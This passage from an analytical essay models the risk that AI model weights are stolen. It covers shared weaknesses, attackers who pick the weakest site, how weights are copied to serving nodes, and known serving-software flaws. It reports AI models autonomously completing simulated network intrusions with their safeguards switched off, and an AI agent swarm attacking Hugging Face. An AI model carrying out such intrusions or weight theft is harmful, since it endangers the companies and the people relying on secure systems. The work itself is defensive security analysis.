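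Some published work puts numbers on weight theft, but for single attempts rather than yearly rates. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, treats a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt to steal its weights in under two months. The same formula applies to repeated attempts. A company that only just met this standard and faced ten independent attempts a year would have a yearly theft probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. RAND's feasibility scores also describe single operations, so converting them into yearly rates would require knowing how many operations target a company each year.

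Dean also assumed that around 1,000 employees of leading US developers could interact with weights in their daily research, and that roughly 0.5 per cent of staff with privileged access were compromised. He considered that share roughly consistent with the proportion of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The 0.5 per cent figure cannot be used directly as s, because it is the share of people compromised at a given time, whereas s is a yearly rate. Dean also defined privileged access as knowledge of the company's research secrets, and staff who know those secrets may have no access to the weights.

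In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an attacker who already controls a server and can read the unencrypted weights gets the file out before the defenders notice. They did not model the initial break-in, so their result is only one factor in p.

Forecasts of single events don't supply a rate either. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7 per cent chance that it would be confirmed before 2027 that the swarm had taken any OpenAI weights. A theft not confirmed by then would not count, so this is not quite a forecast of theft.

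US lawmakers have asked companies for some of the missing data. Representative Ro Khanna asked five AI companies about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, as Alper reported. Complete answers would help establish the number of thefts and attempts. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine companies how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to weights and how that number had changed (Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The answers would give a value for m. The senators did not ask how many copies of the weights exist or at how many sites, and without those figures nobody outside the companies could work out a rate per copy.

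## Shared weaknesses and thieves who choose their target

Thirty sites with a yearly theft risk of 1 per cent each have an exposure of 26 per cent only under two assumptions, neither of which holds for real fleets. The first is that a theft at one site makes a theft at another no more likely. The second is that thefts strike sites at random, as faults strike machines.

Engineers deliberately make the nodes in a fleet identical, because nobody could look after thousands of individually configured servers. On every node they install the same software image, a complete copy of the operating system and programs that a server needs. They manage all the nodes through the same few administrator accounts and deployment tools. A flaw in the image is therefore present on every node, and a password that opens one site may open all of them. A weakness or event that compromises many copies at once is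 called a common cause.

### Splitting each site's risk in two

The nuclear industry led the study of common causes, since a second cooling pump doesn't help a power station if one fault stops both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that makes many components vulnerable to it. If an engineer types her password into a fake login page and that password works at all 30 sites, her mistake is the root cause and the shared password is the coupling factor. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, hardware, maintenance staff, procedures and location, most of which identical nodes share.

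The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most widely used way to put numbers on this. It splits each component's failure rate into a separate part and a shared part. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. For n sites with a yearly theft risk of p each, the same split gives:

P = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^n

The first bracket is the chance that the shared weakness causes no theft that year. It appears only once, however many sites there are. The second is the chance that one site avoids theft from its own separate risks, as all n sites must. If half of a 1 per cent risk is shared, the shared and separate parts are each 0.5 per cent. A fleet of 30 sites then faces one shared risk and 30 separate ones, so the exposure is 1 − 0.995^31, or 14.4 per cent.

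| Share of risk in common (β) | Exposure, 30 sites | Exposure, 60 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 14.4% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

Weaknesses shared by every site set a minimum risk of theft. Each new site adds to that risk only through weaknesses of its own, so if all the weaknesses are shared, adding sites doesn't increase the risk.

Nobody has published a value of β for weight theft. In industrial safety, Rausand and Lundteigen give a range of 0.5 to 10 per cent for the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard, depending on the type of component. An older checklist gives at most 30 per cent, for equipment with the worst score in every category. At 10 per cent, shared weaknesses would hardly matter for a fleet, but β is probably much higher for identical nodes run by one team. The industrial figures describe equipment that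 engineers try to keep separate, and much of it fails through wear, which affects one component at a time, whereas a software flaw exists in every installation of that software from the day it ships.

### Why correlation lowers the chance of any leak

A fleet with one password for everything comes out safer in the table than a fleet of unconnected sites because p stays fixed while the thefts bunch together. Suppose two sites each have a 1 per cent yearly risk, and imagine 10,000 possible years. Each site loses its weights in 100 of them. If the thefts are independent, they coincide in about one year, so the company loses the model in 199 of the 10,000 years. If one shared flaw causes all the thefts, both sites lose their weights in the same 100 years, so the company loses the model in only those 100.

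The average number of stolen copies is the same whether or not the sites share weaknesses. With 30 sites it is 0.3 a year, but if they share all their weaknesses, all 30 copies are stolen in one year out of a hundred and none in the other 99. Since one stolen copy is enough to lose the model, the other 29 thefts do little further harm.

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on a cooling system, which stops only when every pump has stopped. Two independent pumps that each fail 1 per cent of the time both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both fail about once in 930, roughly eleven times as often. Reliability engineers therefore recommend separating components. Following that advice uncritically can make weight theft more likely. If a company splits one administrator system with a 1 per cent risk into 30 separate systems, each with the same risk, its overall risk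 of theft rises from 1 to 26 per cent.

A company does not make its weights safer by using the same password everywhere, because a shared password adds a new risk to each site and leaves the old ones in place. Sharing helps only where it replaces separate risks with a smaller one. Suppose every site runs its own administration at a risk of 1 per cent. A central team could cut that to 0.2 per cent per site, but its own systems would carry a risk of 3 per cent. With 30 sites, the total risk falls from 26 to 8.7 per cent. With three sites, it rises from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent, because the reduction across so few sites is smaller than the risk the central systems add.

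### The shared part grows too

The strongest objection to the last row of the table is that the shared risk doesn't stay at 1 per cent while the fleet doubles. A larger fleet needs more administrators and more integrations, meaning outside tools for monitoring, billing or backups that have permission to act at every site. Each is another way into the shared part.

Suppose each administrator carries a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent and each integration 0.05 per cent. A fleet of 30 sites with 30 administrators and eight integrations has a shared risk of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 per cent. If the company grows to 60 sites with 50 administrators and 14 integrations, the shared risk becomes 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 per cent. The original 30 sites are now riskier even though nothing in those buildings has changed, so the assumption that p is fixed no longer holds.

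Exposure in this example grows more slowly than the number of sites, but it could also grow faster. If every integration can exchange data with every other, eight integrations have 28 possible connections and 14 have 91, so connections would more than triple while the number of sites doubles. Whether that matters depends on how many of the connections have permission to reach the weights, which an outsider can't see.

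The fully shared fleet is still at much lower risk than 30 unconnected sites with a 1 per cent risk each, but its risk grows with the number of people and tools that have fleet-wide access. A company can add sites fairly safely if it keeps those numbers down.

### Several vendors

If a company runs everything on one cloud provider, all its sites share that provider's flaws, and an outage there can stop the whole service. Using several providers is a standard remedy, and Rausand and Lundteigen list diversity of hardware and software among the defences against common-cause failures. But it also makes a leak more likely, because a flaw at any one provider that holds the weights is enough to expose them. If each provider independently has a 1 per cent chance of being down on a given day and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, going from one provider to three cuts the chance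 that all are down from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. It also raises the yearly chance of a leak from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Adding a second provider increases the total risk of theft even if the second is safer than the first. If the first has a risk of 1 per cent and the second 0.5 per cent, using both raises the total to 1.5 per cent. Moving every copy to the second provider and deleting those at the first would lower it to 0.5 per cent.

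Using different vendors does help secrecy when a thief has to get past both vendors' products. If two layers that each fail 3 per cent of the time come from the same vendor and share half of their failures, a thief gets through about 1.5 per cent of the time, or 17 times as often as with independent layers. A company can therefore reduce the risk of theft by buying its two security layers from different vendors, even though storing its weights with two vendors can increase that risk.

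A company that uses several providers can also respond to a flaw at one of them by deleting the weights there and serving customers from the others. With a single provider, it would have to choose between an outage and continued exposure. Having several providers helps in this way only if the company learns of the flaw before a thief uses it. Several providers are also harder to maintain. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and room for human error, and engineers who manage three clouds could make mistakes in three sets of permissions.

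### A thief with a limited number of attempts

A thief compares the available targets and picks the one that looks easiest, whereas nobody chooses which pump fails. Attempts take money and skilled people's time, and a failed one may alert the defenders, so the thief can make only a limited number.

A weakest-link model describes this case. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds at a given site, and let K be the number of attempts that thieves make in a year. If they always attack the site where q is highest, and the attempts are independent, then:

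P = 1 − (1 − q_max)^K

The number of sites doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it changes the weakest site or the number of attempts:

| Fleet | Attempts a year | q at the weakest site | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 equal sites | 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 60 equal sites | 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 30 equal sites and one weak one | 4 | 2% | 7.8% |
| 60 equal sites, twice as many attempts | 8 | 0.5% | 3.9% |

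New sites can bring more attempts. If defenders notice an intrusion and close that route at one site, the thief can try it at another where it is still open. A site in a new country may also be within reach of a criminal group or intelligence service that could not reach the others. If every site attracts its own fixed number of attempts, K rises in proportion to n and the exposure again follows the independent formula. That formula is therefore the special case in which thieves attack every site, which fits untargeted mass attacks reasonably well but a careful state operation poorly.

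New sites can also be weaker than existing ones. Suppose q varies from site to site, with every value between 0 and 1 per cent equally likely. The weakest of 30 sites then has an average q of 0.97 per cent, and the weakest of 60 has 0.98 per cent. Because q cannot exceed 1 per cent in this example, adding sites beyond the thirtieth barely raises the highest q. If there is no such limit, for example because a test server can go live with a default password, each new site could be far weaker than any before it.

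Thieves don't always know which site is weakest, and those who do are more likely to succeed. Suppose an attempt succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time at each of 30 sites and 5 per cent of the time at one other. A thief who picks a site at random has a 0.26 per cent chance of success, while one who picks the weakest has a 5 per cent chance, about 19 times as high. Which site is weakest also depends on the attacker, just as RAND's feasibility scores depend on the class of attacker. A site with excellent software and careless guards may be the strongest against a hacker abroad and the weakest against somebody who can send a burglar.

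In this model, repairing the one weak site in the table cuts exposure from 7.8 to 2.0 per cent. After that, improving any single site doesn't reduce exposure, because the thief goes to one of the other 29. The company has to improve all 30 to reduce it further, so a larger fleet costs more to make safer even when its size adds no risk directly. Identical nodes help here, since one correction to the software image improves every site.

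The shared administrator system is also a possible target. If an attack on it is more likely to succeed than an attack on the weakest site, the thief will choose it, and security at the individual sites will hardly affect the risk of theft.

### Whether AI makes attempts cheap

The weakest-link model's results depend on K, the number of attempts, being small. If AI systems can carry out intrusions by themselves, a thief could attack every site for the price of computing time, and the number of sites would matter again. Under the model, four attempts on 30 equal sites give an exposure of 2.0 per cent. One attempt on each of the 30 sites raises that to 14 per cent, and one attempt on each of 60 sites raises it to 26 per cent.

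The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) used a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

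A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with 26 to 88 per cent, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better at the first range. Its success on the second range and AISI's measurements on shorter tasks are stronger evidence of improvement.

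In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models' goal was administrative control of the simulated company's research systems. In a real fleet, a thief who gained that kind of shared access would be able to get into many machines at once.

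The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With GPT-6 Astra it cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs.

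These results also suggest that K does not account for some of the change. On Zero Energy, one older model always failed and two newer ones always succeeded, so repeated attempts by the same model were far from independent, because they all depended on what that model could do. A thief who had run GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred times might well have gained nothing from the last ninety. Repetition would have helped on "The Last Ones", since a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. Being able to afford many attempts multiplies the risk where a model sometimes succeeds, and a better model can raise q from nearly zero to nearly one.

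The choice of target also matters more with the newer models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, tested the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent on each of the first three categories, so picking easy targets would have made little difference. A thief using GPT-6 Astra would roughly double the chance of success by finding an easy target.

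### What a simulated range cannot show

According to AISI, the range "The Last Ones" had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network from the start. The range therefore measures what a model can do after a break-in when nobody is watching the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

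Zero Energy answers only part of that objection. It ran automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI security staff responded to alerts. One of Windows's built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the simulated company had no cloud services and no real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against concluding that AI can now break into every well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

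Neither test measured theft of weights. The target in Zero Energy was a password hash, a 16-byte scrambled form of a password, and the run counted as a success once the model had it. A thief of weights would still have to find the files, which can total terabytes, and move them past any limits and alarms the company has. In the weakest-link model, the ranges therefore give information only about the break-in part of q.

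Real attacks provide some evidence that the ranges can't. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers used security-testing tools against organisations' internet-facing systems, and some got in. They used no new vulnerabilities, but they could work faster and more persistently at low cost. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports a further NCSC warning that AI tools can find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Such tools increase the number of attempts and reveal which site is weakest.

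These attacks exploited simple weaknesses, and a developer that guards its weights well should have few of those on its main sites. Forgotten servers and small partners are more likely to have them. Even at large organisations, most intrusions start in familiar ways. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of the incidents the NCSC counted at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services.

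A thief who wants to use the strongest models also has to get round their safeguards. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to trick models into cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals make attempts with such models slower and easier to notice, but they don't stop a thief from using models that anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI estimates that these trail the best models by four to six months, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, as Help Net Security reported.

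Defenders can run the same attacks on their own sites. At $168 per attempt, a company could test all 30 of its sites every month for about $60,000 a year, although a real data centre is larger than Zero Energy and would cost more to test. The company would learn which site is weakest and, if the flaw was in the common software image, could fix it everywhere at once. Haigh advised organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, because a thief with the same tools may be looking for the same flaws.

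## How weights travel to the serving machines

After training, a model's weights go into research storage, are converted for release, and are copied to a store in each region and then to the disks and memory of the serving nodes. Each step can leave behind a complete copy and give more people and programs permission to read the weights.

Suppose a company serves a 2 TB model from five regions with 40 nodes in each. Each node has four 96 GB chips, so a replica needs eight nodes and the 200 nodes run 25 replicas. Each node holds an eighth of the weights, 250 GB, in chip memory. Outside chip memory, the company could have seven complete copies of the weights or more than 200, depending on how the nodes fetch them.

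### From master checkpoint to release

The master checkpoint is the final snapshot of the model's weights, saved in the developer's research storage. Researchers who test or adapt the model can usually read it, as can the storage administrators. Programs read it through service accounts, which are login identities for software. An engineer who can log in as a service account, or change the program that runs under it, can read whatever the account can read. A complete list of staff with access to the weights therefore includes these engineers.

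Serving software often needs the weights in a different format from the original checkpoint. According to *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026), engineers at the video-generation company Runway convert each checkpoint to safetensors, a common file format for weights, during deployment. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do more of the work in advance by loading the model once in the exact configuration that will serve customers, then saving each chip's share to disk in the order it will have in the chip's memory. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the original checkpoint takes 805 GB and the four saved shares together take 868 GB, partly because every chip needs its own copy of some weights.

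Conversion adds a second complete set of weights. A company that splits the model differently on two kinds of hardware may need two converted sets. The conversion job's service account also needs read access to the whole master copy. The method from Zhu and colleagues can prepare all the shares on a single chip, so one machine handles the complete model even if no serving node does.

The model registry, a catalogue of releases, lists which version the fleet should load and where to find it. Runway identifies a version by a hash, a short string computed from the model's configuration and the checksum of its weights file. The registry doesn't need to hold any weights. Someone who can only read the registry learns where the file is but still needs permission to open it.

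### One copy in each region

A replication job then copies the release to object storage, a cloud service for large files, in each of the five regions. The job's account can read the release and write to every region. If the release is encrypted, the account usually also needs permission to decrypt it.

Companies can narrow these permissions. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* explains how a customer can name the role (an identity with a set of permissions) that may decrypt a model and limit the regions to which a role may copy it. By default, a customised model is available only in the region and account where the customer created it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). Further copies appear only when somebody starts a copy job, and an administrator can list those jobs to begin an inventory.

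When a partner serves the model, the partner's staff control the regional copies. AWS's *Data protection* describes one deployment account per model developer in every region where Bedrock runs. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developer has no access to them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into the accounts. AWS presents this as protection for customers, because the developer cannot see their prompts, but it also means the developer cannot check for itself who has read the weights there. If all five regions in the example were on Bedrock, there would be five such accounts, and AWS employees would be the ones able to read the copies.

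### The whole file or only a share

How the nodes get the weights makes the biggest difference to the number of copies. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. For a model that spans several nodes, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends either downloading the model to every node or storing it on a file system that all the nodes can reach. KServe's *Multi-node/Multi-GPU Inference with Hugging Face vLLM Serving Runtime* uses a shared disk that several nodes can mount at once. In the example, downloading to every node puts 200 complete files on local disks, 400 TB in all. Shared disks reduce that to five files, one per region, but every node can still read one of them.

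Other loaders fetch less. vLLM also has one that lets each worker process read only its own part of the checkpoint. In *DeepServe* (2025), a serving system for Huawei's Ascend chips, each process likewise loads only the partition it needs. These loaders save time, but they do not by themselves change what a node has permission to read:

| How nodes get the weights | Complete files on local or shared disks | Nodes that can reach a complete copy |
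|---|---|---|
| Every node downloads the whole file | 200 | 200 |
| All nodes in a region use one shared disk | 5 | 200 |
| Each node stores its eighth but may read the whole regional file | 0 | 200 |
| Each node stores its eighth and may read nothing else | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into any given node in a year. If there are about 200 nodes and each can reach a complete copy of the weights, the chance that a break-in exposes the weights is about 2 per cent a year. If each node can read only its own eighth, independent break-ins would almost never yield all eight parts, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from single failures that compromise many nodes at once.

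Restricting a node to its own share of the weights can be awkward, because storage permissions usually apply to files or folders. If chips on different nodes split every matrix between them, each node needs a slice of nearly every file in an ordinary checkpoint, so its account must be able to open them all. Files packed separately for each chip, like those of Zhu and colleagues, load fastest and are also the easiest to restrict, because the company can give each account only the files it needs.

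In the example, full separation would take 40 service accounts, one for each of the eight positions in each of the five regions. Each account could read an eighth of one regional copy. Many companies would find a single account for all 200 nodes simpler, but anyone who stole its credentials could read all five regional files.

### Copies in memory

Weights usually pass through a node's main memory on their way from disk to the chips, and the operating system may keep them there in case another program needs the same file. *DeepServe* loads weights into main memory in advance. According to AWS's documentation for Neuron, the software for its own AI chips, an application that manages shared memory itself must allocate room for the full checkpoint for each serving process on the machine. If the processes rely on the operating system's file cache instead, they can all use the same memory.

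In the example, the chips' memory holds 25 complete sets of weights, each split into eighths. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background process for SGLang, another open-source serving program, that keeps the weights in memory when the serving program crashes, so the restarted program doesn't have to read them from disk again. A count of replicas in service would therefore leave out weights still in memory on replicas whose serving program has crashed. The developers still list security hardening among their plans.

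The table shows every step of the release. The last column lists the people and accounts that would typically have access, although companies differ.

| Stage | Complete copies if nodes store the whole file | Complete copies if nodes store only shares | Who can typically read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master checkpoint | 1 | 1 | Researchers, conversion job, storage administrators |
| Converted release | 1 | 1 | Release engineers, conversion and replication jobs |
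| Model registry | 0 | 0 | Holds only names, checksums and locations |
| Regional storage | 5 | 5 | Node accounts, replication job, cloud administrators |
| Node disks | 200 | 0 | Serving program, node administrators |
| Main memory while loading | Up to 200 | 0 | Serving program, node administrators |
| Chip memory | 25, each split over 8 nodes | 25, each split over 8 nodes | Serving program, node administrators |

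Not counting copies in memory, the company has 207 complete files with one design and seven with the other. It can encrypt the seven and keep the keys elsewhere, but a cached file on a running node is readable in practice because the serving program has to be able to open it.

### How fast the weights move

Starting a large model used to take long enough to affect how many replicas a company kept. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports that at H Company, which runs AI agents, a new replica of the largest models took up to 27 minutes to start, so the company had to choose between slow responses and keeping idle chips on in case they were needed. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) reports that loading DeepSeek-R1 takes several minutes from a local disk and up to tens of minutes from remote storage.

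Storage links are far slower than the links between machines in a cluster. Farias and Sammons put downloads from cloud storage at roughly 2 to 10 gigabits a second per worker and the links between GPU nodes at 200 to 400. Sending 250 GB to a node would take more than three minutes at 10 gigabits a second and five seconds at 400.

Many recent systems use peer-to-peer transfer, in which a new replica copies its weights from one that is already running. At Runway, one worker downloads a release and later workers receive it from a peer that has already loaded it. The company releases software dozens of times a day, often without changing the weights. The system avoids 347 TB of transfer a day.

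NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes a similar system. If ten replicas each downloaded DeepSeek-V4 Pro, they would pull about 8 TB of identical data into the cluster. ModelExpress downloads the model once, then copies it from chip to chip. It can move the weights and some compiled code to a new replica in under 10 seconds. Every replica that has loaded successfully becomes a source for the next one.

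Zhu and colleagues copied weights to new replicas in a chain, with each new replica reading from the one before it and passing the data on while the rest was still arriving. If eight new replicas all read from one running replica instead, they share its outgoing link, and each gets about an eighth of the speed. With the chain, each chip in eight new replicas received data at about 715 GB a second, up from 105 when all eight read from one replica.

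Similar systems move weights during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model generates answers and the trainer adjusts the weights based on how good the answers are. Inference machines produce those answers and need new weights after every step, so an unreleased model can be on many of them well before customers can use it. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) and Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) both report much faster updates. vLLM (2026) contrasts the standard method, which broadcasts the full weights to every inference worker, with a newer one that sends each worker only the part it needs. The newer method was built for speed, but it also reduces the number of machines that receive the whole model.

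| Source | What was timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Full startup, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 8 min | 1 min 44 s |
| LMSYS | Reloading weights after a restart, Ling-2.6-1T | 495 s | 0.63 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | Copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro to several replicas | 87 s | 0.32 s |
| LMSYS | Training update, Kimi-K2 | 53 s | 7.2 s |
| Prime Intellect | Training update, GLM-5.2 | 60–90 s | About 4 s |

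These figures all come from the systems' own developers, and they measure different things. The 0.32-second figure covers only movement between chips in one rack, after one replica has loaded. The 0.63-second figure applies only when the weights are still in the chips' memory.

The sources also differ on how much of the startup time is spent loading weights. LMSYS found that reading weights from disk took about 94 per cent of the startup time for Ling-2.6-1T. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) measured only 5 to 11 per cent in its tests, where the longest stage was compiling code for the chips. The share depends on model size, storage speed and how much the software compiles. A company whose replicas spend most of their startup time compiling would gain little from copying weights faster.

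### Quick to start, quick to copy

If an unauthorized machine could pass as a new replica, a system that fills new replicas within seconds would send it the weights just as quickly. Peer-to-peer transfer also increases the number of places that hand out weights. The company in the example has five stores to watch if regional storage is the only source, but with peer-to-peer transfer all 200 nodes can supply their part of the weights, and the storage service's access log doesn't show those transfers.

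Access control in these systems can be coarse. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, a running replica publishes a handle to its memory once and does not control who reads it after that. The security check is per user, so all participating machines must run under the same user account. This is reasonable for a rack that runs one model for one team. On a shared rack, that account would need the same protection as the weights.

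Fast transfers also leave less time to react to an alert, and large transfers become routine. Another copy of the 2 TB model would add only about 0.6 per cent to the 347 TB of daily transfer that Runway's system replaces. An alarm based on volume alone would probably miss it, so the company has to check which machine is requesting the weights. NVIDIA's system could run this check in the central service that matches new replicas with sources, although the weights never pass through that service. RAND's SL2 already includes logging all sensitive interactions with the weights.

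Zhu and colleagues measured the 715 GB a second inside a cluster, but a thief has to get the weights out through the data centre's connection to the outside world, where an output-rate limit would apply. Faster loading therefore matters most where an intruder can already reach the outside from a machine that holds only part of the model, because the intruder can then fetch the rest quickly.

Fast loading can also reduce the number of copies. LMSYS estimates that copying DeepSeek-R1 from a running replica avoids storing about 600 GB on local disk or in main memory. ModelExpress can stream a model from object storage to the chips without writing it to the node's disk. A company that can start replicas quickly also needs fewer spares. A fleet that copies from peers, keeps no files on its nodes and admits only verified machines seems safer than one with 200 cached files. But a fleet that lets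 any machine on the network join the copying could easily be worse than the one with cached files.

### Flaws in the serving software

All of these restrictions depend on the node's software working as intended. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that inference servers hold the weights themselves, so a single compromised server can do severe damage. Public reports of flaws in this software go back several years, and most describe a missing check on who is connecting or a permission that was too broad.

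Model servers receive outside requests while they have the weights loaded, so flaws in them are particularly serious. In 2023 the security company Oligo disclosed ShellTorch, a group of flaws in the model server TorchServe that could let an outsider run code on the machine and so read or replace its models. Operators had to upgrade to version 0.8.2, restrict where the server could load models from, and close its management interface to the network. In 2025 the security company Wiz reported flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server that together could give a remote attacker full control without a password. NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07.

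vLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw in 2025 that affected its connection to Mooncake, a transfer engine that LMSYS also uses to copy weights between replicas. Someone on the network could have run code on the server, and version 0.8.5 closed the hole. In early 2026 they fixed another flaw that could let a malicious video in a request do the same, in version 0.14.1.

Containers let companies run programs separately on one machine. They share the machine's operating system, so a flaw in the layer between them can remove the separation. In 2025 Wiz reported such a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the chips. A malicious container could take control of the whole machine, including other customers' models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Companies that never ran outsiders' containers on machines holding their own weights were much less exposed.

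A storage token is a credential that gives whoever holds it access to certain files. Microsoft researchers published one in 2020 so that people could download open-source AI models, but it covered the entire storage account. Wiz reported in 2023 that the token exposed 38 TB of data, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft revoked the token. Its settings allowed this access, so no one needed to exploit a software flaw. The remedy is to issue tokens that expire soon and cover only the files the user needs, which for a serving node means one share of one model.

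Administration interfaces that require no login are a recurring problem. Ray distributes work over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a model across several nodes. Ray let anyone who could reach its job interface run code on the cluster. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it intended Ray only for trusted networks. Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers were using the interface on clusters left open to the internet. Anyscale fixed several other Ray flaws in 2023 and added optional token authentication in 2025.

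vLLM has similar limits today. According to vLLM's *Security*, its API key protects only some of the server's interfaces, and others, including one that pauses the model, need no key. The developers recommend placing the server behind a proxy that lets through only approved requests, and never switching on its development mode in production. Traffic between nodes is also insecure by default and needs an isolated network. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a rule against sending weights over unencrypted channels, so an operator who sends weights over such links with the default settings would fall short of it.

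A fix helps only once every node is running it, and installing one often means restarting the replicas. If the company in the example restarts its 25 replicas one at a time and each takes 27 minutes, as H Company's slowest did, the restarts take more than 11 hours. At the 1 minute 44 seconds that NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, they take about 43 minutes. Fast loading makes it much easier to follow the advice of the NCSC's Haigh to patch within hours.

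## More regions, more partners, and the weight leaks so far

A developer can patch its own nodes within hours, but it has to wait for partners to patch theirs. Expanding to a new region often means adding a partner, because a developer that wants copies in a new country usually uses a cloud provider that already has data centres there. New regions and new partners add different risks, though, and a developer can add either without the other.

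### What a new region adds

A new region brings new buildings, which technicians have to enter to replace broken disks and chips. They may have no login to the nodes, but they have physical access to the hardware. Local contractors and importers also handle equipment that the developer's usual suppliers would otherwise have delivered, so there are more opportunities for someone to tamper with a server before it is switched on.

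Opening a region in another country also exposes the weights to that country's government. Its courts or police can order the operator to hand over a server or the data on it, and may forbid the operator to tell the developer. A seized disk may hold only encrypted files, but a government that forces the operator to cooperate while a replica is running could get the readable weights from the replica's memory. The developer would then lose control of the weights, even if local law doesn't call this theft.

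Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American cloud providers to hand over data the providers control, even if it is stored abroad. Both German and American authorities can therefore order an American provider to hand over data stored in its Frankfurt region.

A government can also gain from a company's presence without asking for any weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Rodriguez and Harris interviewed Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing weights. He said Chinese regulations require any organisation with a presence in the country to report the software vulnerabilities it finds to the government, which passes them on to its offensive cyber organisations. If that is right, a company with one site in China could have to disclose a flaw in software it also runs at every other site.

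The risk from a region therefore varies greatly by country. Nevo noted that the stronger state groups may have legal cover for their crimes and access to the internet's main cables. Both would be easy to use against a site on such a state's own territory.

### What a new partner adds

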